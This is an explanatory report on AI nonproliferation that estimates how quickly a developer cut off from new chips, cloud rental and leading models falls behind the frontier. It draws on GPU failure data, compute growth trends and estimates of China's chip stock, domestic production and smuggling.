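# How fast a developer cut off from AI chips and models falls behind the frontier, and what that means for nonproliferation

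## What a cut-off developer keeps, what it loses, and how its lag is measured

Nonproliferation policy for artificial intelligence tries to limit who can build or run the most capable AI models. Governments do this mainly by controlling hardware, because advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Some model makers also limit who may use their products. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date and the developers that make them. A cut-off developer is a state, company or group that has lost some or all access to new advanced chips, rented computing power or leading models. It still has the chips it owns, the models it has already trained or downloaded, and the know-how of its staff. How much the controls achieve depends on how useful these remain one year or five years later.

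### Chips, weights, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and needs the cooling and power of a data centre. Such chips are tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than the processor in an ordinary computer, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* on the website If Anyone Builds It. Compute means either the amount of arithmetic these chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or their capacity to perform it. Because one chip may be several times faster than another, *AI Chip Users*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts each developer's chips in H100 equivalents.

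A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs a vast amount of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each error to improve its answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the weights stay fixed and chips compute a reply to the user's input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's help, in as many copies as the available chips can hold.

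OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* That is about 2.4 million chip-days, so a developer with 1,000 of the same chips would need more than six years to do the same work. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of the newer H100s. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

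Running one copy of a finished model is limited by the memory needed to hold its weights. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) ran a copy on eight of its own recent chips. Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out chips, ran one for $64 an hour on 32 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.56 terabytes in total. A developer can therefore run a frontier model on 32 chips, though that is too few to train one in a useful time.

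A halt in chip supply does almost no harm to a single user who already has a good model and needs it for a single purpose. It does more harm to a company, because the chips it uses to serve customers come out of the same fixed stock it needs to build its next model. Most of the world's AI compute goes to inference, because so many people use the models at once, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Among developers, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that most compute spending goes to experiments, which test ideas before a developer risks a large training run on them.

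### Four things a developer can lose

Policy discussions often treat "access to compute" as one thing. A developer can in fact lose four things separately, and each loss works differently.

- It can lose the right to buy chips. Its own stock then stops growing, while everything already installed goes on working.
- It can lose the ability to rent chips abroad. Renting is the fastest way to get compute. Cloud companies often let customers have hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months at almost no notice, enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP, the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes. When a lease ends, the developer keeps the weights it trained and loses the capacity.
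- It can lose the use of leading models. That takes away a tool for its programmers and researchers, and also the raw material for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Its country can lose access to chipmaking equipment. This does nothing to the developer's present stock. It limits the home-made chips that would have replaced or enlarged that stock some years later.

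US controls reached these four in stages. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted chipmaking equipment. Those organisations could still rent the chips until a rule of November 2026, because BIS had held since 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of some model weights, but BIS never enforced it and has now formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Keeping restricted developers away from leading models has therefore fallen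 largely to the companies that make them.

Two Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot, now face the loss of both leading models to distill and rented compute. According to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. The new limits on rented compute could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. These accounts are anonymous, and a developer under pressure may have reasons to blame American policy for a late product. They are still consistent with how these losses slow development, since a developer needs leading models to distill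 even if it has chips, and needs chips even if it has data.

### Lag, catch-up time and compute gap

"How far behind" can refer to three quantities. The lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current capability. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current capability. The compute gap is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.

Suppose a leader scores 100 on some scale of ability and gains 20 points a year, while a cut-off developer scores 90 and gains 5. The leader was at 90 six months ago, so the lag is six months. The follower needs two years to reach 100, so the catch-up time is two years. The lag is the 10-point gap divided by the leader's rate of gain, and the catch-up time is the same gap divided by the follower's rate. The two figures are equal only when both developers improve at the same rate. Controls that slow the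 follower therefore lengthen its catch-up time immediately, but the lag grows only over time. After a year, the leader is at 120, the follower is at 95, and the lag is 15 months.

Comparisons of real Chinese and American models show the same split. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed Kimi K3 about five months behind the best public American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates one underlying ability from many tests. But the trend line for Chinese models does not reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027. That is eleven months after Mythos Preview's release, which is the date scaling01 counts from, and nearly eight months after Kimi K3's. The projection assumes that the trend continues, and a new round of restrictions could break it.

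The lag is easier to measure because it concerns the past, but the measurement is less reliable than it looks. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models, and the analyst must either use the dates of those two models or fit a smooth curve through everyone's releases. The choice of test matters more. On another popular index, which leans towards short coding jobs and tasks that models carry out as agents, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only a month and a half behind. Release dates also understate the lag, because the leaders use their best models before they sell them. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement.

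The compute gap depends just as heavily on what is counted. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China, a threefold gap before allowing for the better American chips. The gap between companies is wider. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI. The gap between single sites is wider still. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, about a fourteenfold gap. Harithas argues that national totals are the wrong measure, since China needs only to gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the American leaders. That is right for a state that can direct its companies'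 hardware, but the relevant measure for a company that owns a fixed number of chips and competes for the rest is its own total.

The compute gap, however it is measured, does not convert directly into months, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, a developer that adopts it has in effect tripled its chips. If both sides adopt it, a tenfold gap stays tenfold, so better methods narrow the gap only when they help the follower more than the leader.

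### Three senses of decay

A cut-off developer's stock of chips and models can decay by doing less than it did before, by falling behind the frontier, or by falling behind the defences that others build with frontier models. Policymakers who say a rival's AI is "going stale" may mean any of these, which happen at very different speeds.

What the stock itself can do declines slowly. Chips fail and data centres need spare parts, but model weights are files and do not wear out. Better software also gets more from the same machines. A post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reports that a new technique raised Kimi K3's speed on one type of Nvidia chip from 118 to 370 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user. A small model guesses the next several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is quicker than producing them one by one. The chips' total output need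 not rise as much. The Hyperstack run also suggests that software can get more from existing chips, since it ran Kimi K3 on the H100, which was not on the model's list of supported hardware. In training, too, a fixed stock can produce a better model next year than this year. The developer's absolute capability may well rise for some time after the cut-off.

A cut-off developer still falls behind the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the standard explanation in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Each year, cheaper hardware and better algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level. This has an access effect, as more developers can afford that level, and a performance effect, as every developer gets a better model for the same money. The largest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they reach new capabilities first and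 stay ahead while older ones spread. They have also raised their spending faster than anyone else, which widens their lead.

The model initially assumes that everyone benefits equally from progress, but a cut-off developer is barred from buying the cheaper hardware. The access effect still operates for such a developer, but only through better algorithms. Even those arrive unevenly, because frontier developers have grown reluctant to publish their methods and the knowledge now spreads through leaks, job changes and independent rediscovery.

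The third kind of decay depends on what other people do. A model that can find flaws in software keeps that skill for as long as someone runs it, but the flaws it finds lose their value once a stronger model has found them and the owners have repaired them. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to be able to offer this sort of protection, and to keep some advantage even if models stop improving, because they can run more copies. They doubt that such protection works in every field. In biology, a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. An old model can therefore become nearly harmless in software security but remain as dangerous in biology as when it was new.

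### Two aims under one name

"Nonproliferation" covers two aims that need different evidence. One is to keep a rival behind. Harithas is open about this, writing that American policy aims to push China "back as far as possible" while the United States races towards human-level AI. The other is to keep a particular dangerous capability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, out of certain hands, or out of anyone's. Such a capability is a fixed threshold, and it stays just as dangerous when the frontier moves on unless defences have improved too. Officials seldom specify which aim they mean. For example, BIS (2026) presents its rule on rented compute as a way to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security, which fits either aim.

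Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, makes this distinction explicit and argues that algorithmic progress weakens any policy meant to keep a developer below a dangerous level. His proxy for that level is 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training runs. He argues that China may reach the equivalent of that level within a few years through better algorithms alone. The proxy is crude and dated, since no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP in early 2024 and Grok 4 has since used about five times as much. But the argument also applies to other thresholds. CNAS, a Washington think tank, has forecast that the cost of training to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, even as a lack of new hardware widens the relative gap. Part of that fall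 comes from better chips, so costs would fall more slowly for a cut-off developer.

Some dangerous abilities may not need a frontier model. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took, and Pilz and colleagues point out that similar tools could matter for biological weapons. Limits on the largest training runs do little to restrict models of that size.

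The two aims also need different measures. Lag shows how far behind the controls keep a rival, while catch-up time shows how long they delay its access to a capability the frontier has only just reached. In the example above, suppose that 100 points marks the threshold of serious danger. The cut-off developer crosses it after two years, when the leader is at 140. By then its lag has grown from six months to two years, so the developer is further behind than when it was cut off, but the controls no longer keep the dangerous capability from it.

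## How fast a stock of AI chips wears out

A chip can lose its usefulness in three ways. It can break. It can still work, but its owner can lose access to the spare parts, repairs and firmware (built-in software) updates that keep the machine around it running. Or newer chips can do the same job so much more cheaply that it is worth replacing. Most public debate about how long AI chips last concerns this third process, called economic obsolescence. But a developer that cannot buy replacements loses computing power only through breakage and lost support, and field data suggest that breakage is slow.

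### What Meta's interruptions measured

The most quoted failure figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model released in 2024. The run used 16,384 H100s, which are GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 stops over 54 days, of which 47 were planned. Of the other 419, faulty GPUs caused 148 and the GPUs' memory caused 72. Those 220 stops amount to 1.3 per 100 chips, or about nine per 100 chips over a year at the same rate, hence the common claim that 9% of such chips fail annually. The paper is slightly inconsistent, since it also gives the 148 as 30.1% of the unplanned stops, which would be 126. The smaller count would lower the annual rate to about 8%.

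An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has died, though. All the chips were training one model in step, so a fault in any of them could stop the whole job, which then restarted from the last saved copy. The faulty chip often needs only a reset. An H100's memory, for instance, has spare rows, and when a row goes bad, the chip replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days. One bad machine can also stop a job repeatedly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrupted arithmetic caused 37 interruptions in a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, and that engineers traced them all to seven servers. Meta also measures training failures and hardware swaps separately, as *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) explains. The 9% is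 therefore probably an upper bound on the share of chips that Meta lost.

The later run also had a lower rate on the same measure, about 3% a year against Llama 3's 9%. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 eight-GPU servers, and GPU memory or faulty GPU computation caused about 30% of them. Some of the faults listed under other devices also involved GPUs, and including that whole category would raise the rate to about 5%. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". A cut-off developer could copy Meta's diagnostic software, but it has less freedom to set doubtful chips aside.

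### Counts of replaced chips

Owners who count replacements find far lower rates. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, covering 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s produced 14,821 critical errors, or one every 1.4 hours across the system, but staff replaced only four A100s, all of which had failed to start. They replaced two H100s after memory errors that the chips' spare memory rows could not fix. That is 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s per year.

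With only two failures, the true H100 rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Delta's chips were also working only about half the time, at a mild 40°C or so. The count excludes an initial testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced bad hardware. Failures are frequent at first, level off for a long time, then rise as parts wear out, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. A developer cut off just after a large delivery would still face the early failures.

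Newer chips may also be more prone to memory errors. Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as its A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, which has 96 gigabytes to the A100's 40 but no more spare rows. Replacing a faulty row with a spare failed eight times on the H100s in 146 days and never on the A100s in 895 days.

The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee offers a much larger sample of 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100 chips. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, found that between January 2020 and May 2022, 112 of them (0.4%) had a double-bit error, which is a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. The monthly number of such errors stayed roughly level, so there was no sign of memory wearing out in that period. Some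 chips stayed in service after an error. The staff retired 11 of the 33 chips that had more than one.

*Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024), from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), recounts that OLCF planned to shut down its Summit supercomputer after five years but ran it for a sixth. In Summit's final month, only about 0.5% of its nodes (the individual servers) were idle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer gets virtual farewell on Zoom*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports similar endurance. Its head, Matt Garman, said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server and had sold out of them, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). That is weaker evidence than a failure log, because AWS may have replaced chips inside servers it never retired.

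GPUs failed much sooner in Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, lasting about 2.8 years on average. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this figure to assume that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year. Some units failed much earlier than expected, and the replacements fitted in 2017 lasted longer, which points to a problem with the original parts more than a general limit on GPU life. Still, Titan had 18,688 GPUs, so a cut-off developer could end up with an entire generation of unreliable chips and have no better one to replace it.

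### From a failure rate to a surviving stock

If every working chip has the same chance of failing in any year, the stock shrinks exponentially:

N(t) = N₀ exp(−wt)

Here N₀ is the number of chips at the cut-off, w is the yearly failure rate, and N(t) is the number still working after t years. The formula assumes that the developer replaces no chips and that the failure rate does not change as the chips age.

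| Evidence | Yearly rate (w) | Chips left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Titan's GPUs, as used in *GATE* | 30% | 22% |
| GPU and memory interruptions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 9% | 64% |
| The same measure for the later run that Salpekar and colleagues describe | 3% | 86% |
| H100s replaced on Delta, from Cui and colleagues | 0.8% | 96% |
| A100s replaced on Delta, from Cui and colleagues | 0.4% | 98% |

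The formula works for about five years but not indefinitely. At 0.4% a year, half of Delta's A100s would still be running after more than a century, which is implausible because failure rates eventually rise again, as in the bathtub curve. Nobody has published data that show when, so any failure rate beyond about nine years is a guess. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, according to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, on the investment newsletter Data Gravity. Zeoli adds that neither company did so because the chips had stopped working.

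Hard use might bring the upturn forward, but studies disagree. Oles and colleagues found that V100s with heavier use over their lives were more prone to memory errors, as were chips whose power draw swung up towards its limit, while temperature mattered little. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), which covers A100s on three clusters, found no strong link with temperature, power or use. Neither study tracked chips that trained frontier models around the clock for years. For a developer that intends to run its whole stock at full capacity, 3% is a safer planning figure than Delta's 0.4%, and 9% is a pessimistic one.

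### The argument over three years or six

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of understating their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry objected that they spread the price of their chips over five or six years, although Nvidia now brings out a new design roughly every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. A chip that costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, adds $6,667 a year to costs if the price is spread over six years and $13,333 if it is spread over three. The longer period makes profits look higher in the early years.

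Some of those who expect short lives also cite physical wear. Their usual source is an unnamed Google architect who said in 2024 that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. The Summit and Delta records contradict this, at least for those machines' workloads. Burry's own argument is about earnings, for which rental prices are better evidence. Zeoli's figures show the H100 renting for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The A100 cost $4.10 an hour on AWS in 2020 and now costs between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year.

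These prices partly support both sides. Rents fell far enough that a chip earns much of its money early. In Zeoli's model, an H100 bought in 2023 earns half of its six-year total in the first two years. But customers still rent old chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed a contract in 2026 for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, responded to Burry that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully in use. Both companies profit when investors believe that chips have long lives, and AI companies' demand for computing power was unusually high at the time. A glut of new chips could push old ones out of the market even if they all still worked.

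This argument mostly does not apply to a cut-off developer. A cloud company with limited space and electricity has to consider whether a new chip would earn more in an A100's slot, but a developer that cannot buy the new chip only has to consider whether the old one's output is worth the cost of running it. Zeoli puts that cost at about $0.40 an hour for an A100, well under half of its lowest current rent. Price competition still matters to a cut-off company that sells AI services, because rivals with newer chips can undercut it, but not to a government that wants a model for its own use.

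Economic obsolescence can help a developer cut off from AI chips, because the chips that other owners retire to make room for better ones are a source of supply if it can get round the controls on resale. A dealer offered 9,600 decommissioned A100s on eBay for $60 million, or $6,250 a chip with the servers' CPUs included, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*.

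### Running the machines without a supplier

Old chips use more electricity for the same work. An H100 does about three times as much training arithmetic as an A100 for less than twice the power, so the A100 needs nearly twice the energy per operation, and later chips widen the gap. Electricity accounts for only about five cents of the $0.40 an hour it costs to run an A100, and most of the rest goes on data centre space. A developer with a fixed stock of chips also has a fixed demand for power, so their inefficiency limits the developer mainly where electricity is scarce or where it adds less efficient home-made chips to the old ones.

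Losing vendor repairs could shrink a developer's stock of working hardware much more than permanent chip failures alone. IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month on its AI clusters, many of which the vendor had to fix, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping models running through such faults. If every failure were permanent, 30% of the hardware would be left after five years at the lower rate and less than 5% at the higher rate. The actual loss would depend on which parts break, and the best small-scale evidence suggests that these are often replaceable.

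*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running language models on 128 second-hand V100s. The operators had tested the chips beforehand and removed weak ones. Out of 58 incidents, a software reset cleared 50. The other eight needed new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. Ordinary processors and network cards are harder to keep from a determined buyer than AI chips, because far more companies sell them. A developer who can't get these parts can build one working server from two broken ones. Summit's staff similarly moved GPUs between nodes to improve reliability.

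Stripping machines for parts still reduces capacity, because the spares come out of the same stock. In 2021 OLCF bought 54 extra nodes for Summit, about 1% of the machine, and earmarked them as spare parts in case of a sixth year of operation (OLCF 2021). Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long training run on 608 H100s and found that it needed 31 more, or 5%, to stay available 99.9% of the time. If recovery from a fault took five minutes instead of 2.2 hours, the reserve it needed fell to 2%. *DumpsterCluster* kept 10% in reserve. A developer that loses 3% of its chips a year and holds 5% of the survivors in reserve would have about 82% of its original stock in use after five years, or 61% if it loses 9% a year.

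Other parts of a data centre wear out too. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes how the facility had to replace Summit's failing storage system to keep the machine running for its extra year. The replacement held 50 petabytes, a fifth of the old system's capacity. Storage is easier to buy than AI chips, but a developer under a broad embargo would have to find that too.

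Chips keep working after their software support ends. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, in August 2025, but owners can keep using earlier versions without new fixes. Delta's H100s were far less prone than its A100s to hangs in one of the chip's control processors, and Cui and colleagues credit this partly to better drivers, the software that lets a computer operate the chip. Fixes matter most when a chip is new. After Meta added AMD's MI350X chips to its data centres, its engineers more than halved their peak training-failure rate by working through faults that appeared only at large scale, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*. A developer that lost its supplier a few months after buying a new type of chip would have to find and fix such faults alone. Old chips with settled software are safer in this respect. Updates can also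 do harm. After a new operating system went onto Summit in August 2021, failures of one memory-repair function jumped, though nearly all of them came from a handful of users' programs.

Faults also cut output more when the chips have to work as one machine. A training cluster that stops for every fault loses more time as it grows, because faults come more often and restarts take longer. Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery of up to ten minutes, which would leave 44%. They raised that to 80% by splitting the cluster into groups, so that the others keep training while one recovers. A cut-off developer with a few thousand chips would lose much less time, even if its whole cluster stopped for every fault. It would, however, need engineers who can find a chip that gives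 wrong results without reporting an error, which took Meta from several hours to several days.

Running a finished model doesn't require such a cluster. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so a developer with 1,000 could run 31 copies at once. If chips failed at the pessimistic rate of 9% a year, it could still run 19 copies after five years, assuming it kept no chips in reserve. It could serve fewer people, but each copy would be as capable as on the day of the cut-off.

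## How fast the frontier's computing power outgrows a restricted stock

A cut-off developer that loses about 3% of its chips a year still has most of its computing power after five years. Its rivals multiply theirs in that time, so the compute gap widens almost entirely because of their purchases. How fast it widens depends on whether one measures the largest training runs, the world's supply of AI chips or the power of a single chip, since these grow at different rates.

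### Growth at the frontier

Training compute has grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Chip supply has grown more slowly. The AI chips sold each quarter have 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier, down from about six times in 2023. A dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, found that the speed of the leading ones grew about 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year.

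Training runs have grown because developers use better chips, connect more of them and train for longer. Training budgets have grown 3.5-fold a year to pay for the extra chips and time. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in training compute. The largest runs have grown faster than the world's chip supply because developers have put a rising share of it into single runs. That cannot go on for long, because if runs grow fivefold a year and supply 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year, unless runs keep getting longer.

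Growth in the largest training runs may already have slowed. Grok 4's run was still the largest known in mid-2026, a year after the model's release. On the old trend, a run about five times as large should have appeared by then. Developers now disclose little about their training, so a larger run may exist. The size of the largest data centre, however, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

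For a developer whose stock stays fixed, the compute gap after t years is

G(t) = G₀ gᵗ exp(wt)

where G₀ is the gap at the cut-off, g is the leader's yearly growth factor and w is the yearly rate of chip failure. At 3% a year, failures widen the gap by only 16% over five years. The table leaves them out and shows how many times wider the gap becomes through growth alone.

| What grows | Yearly factor (g) | After one year | After three years | After five years |
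|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5 | 5 | 125 | 3,100 |
| Largest data centre | 3.3 | 3.3 | 35 | 380 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 98 |
| Speed of one chip in leading clusters | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 | 10 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 7 |

The 3,100 figure is an extrapolation that probably won't come true. If training compute grew fivefold a year for five years from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, a training run would use about 1.6×10^30 FLOP. At 200,000 H100s for every 10^27 FLOP, that run would need more than 300 million H100s.

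The 2.5-fold rate is the best guide to total stocks. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total computing power ever sold also grows 2.5-fold a year, and chips from the latest twelve months make up about 60% of it. In the first year that a developer is cut off, the industry therefore buys more computing power than it had in all previous years combined. Even if nobody raised their budget, the developer would fall behind because performance per dollar keeps improving. A rival that spent the same sum on chips each year would get seven times as much computing power for its money after five years.

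### How much computing power China has

China is the best-documented case of a restricted developer, although the restriction is only partial. Its companies have bought some American chips legally, used Chinese ones, obtained smuggled ones and rented others abroad. Nobody outside the Chinese government has a full count of these chips, and the government may not either.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity to get about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. In a companion article, another ChinaTalk writer estimated 2.8 million from the computing that China's AI services seem to need. The agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are right, since the second writer admits to a good deal of "vibes-based guessing".

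China's AI computing capacity was 2,185 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 operations a second) at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to official figures reported by the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). If officials count 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, that equals about 2.2 million H100s. The official total covers only machines inside China.

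The highest recent estimate of China's compute comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. IFP puts it at 4.6 million H100 equivalents now and forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). About a million of the current total is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The forecast implies 1.9-fold growth in a year, slower than the growth in world chip sales, even though IFP made it before the November rule on rented compute.

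The estimates differ by a factor of two, but because the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months, that difference shifts any forecast of the gap by only about nine months. Buildings and electricity are a less likely bottleneck than chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China against 56 in the United States, a ratio of 2.3, much smaller than any estimate of the gap in compute.

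### Chinese chips and their bottlenecks

At the end of 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, had a small but growing share. IFP expected Huawei's 2026 output to reach 1–2% of American production, while an Epoch AI estimate cited by ServerNews put it at less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships.

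China can make a large number of the processors themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, could process 60,000 wafers a month at its most advanced level in 2026, and that Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. But according to an essay from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40–50% more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and reportedly yields about a third as many working chips.

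The scarcer part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor that hold a model's weights and feed them to it. A processor without HBM is useless for large models. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. But Huawei is also limited to older manufacturing processes, so Nvidia gets more computing out of each gigabyte of memory, nearly three times as much now and a projected nine times by 2028. Together, these ratios imply that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and will produce 100 times as much in 2028. Because Huawei gets less computing from each gigabyte, smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028 would still leave it making only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

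Huawei hopes to get round the problem by stacking circuits vertically, though Epoch AI doesn't expect the first Ascend chip of this kind until 2030. Its other plans have moved faster. IFP wrote that Huawei would have no chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei now says its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Even a good chip adds little to total computing power if Huawei can make only a few. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another advocate of controls, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects the ratio to reach 17 by 2027.

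### Legal sales and smuggling

The quickest way for China to enlarge its stock would be to buy American chips legally. In January 2026 the US government agreed to consider licences for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). IFP calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could previously buy, and that it would let Chinese developers build supercomputers close to the top American ones at about 50% higher cost. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. Buyers must also screen their customers to keep out prohibited users.

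Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Since an H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, they would also have raised IFP's estimate of China's stock by about two-thirds. But Nvidia's shipments of that generation had halted by the end of November, Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Analysts told the newspaper that companies planning to run models on H200s would have to change course.

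Smuggling has turned out to be much larger than early estimates suggested. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) roughly estimated that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would enter China that year, and that a determined effort might bring in tens of thousands a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute at the time. Indictments and press investigations support nearly 300,000 of these, so the low end of the range is fairly solid and the rest is inference about undetected smuggling.

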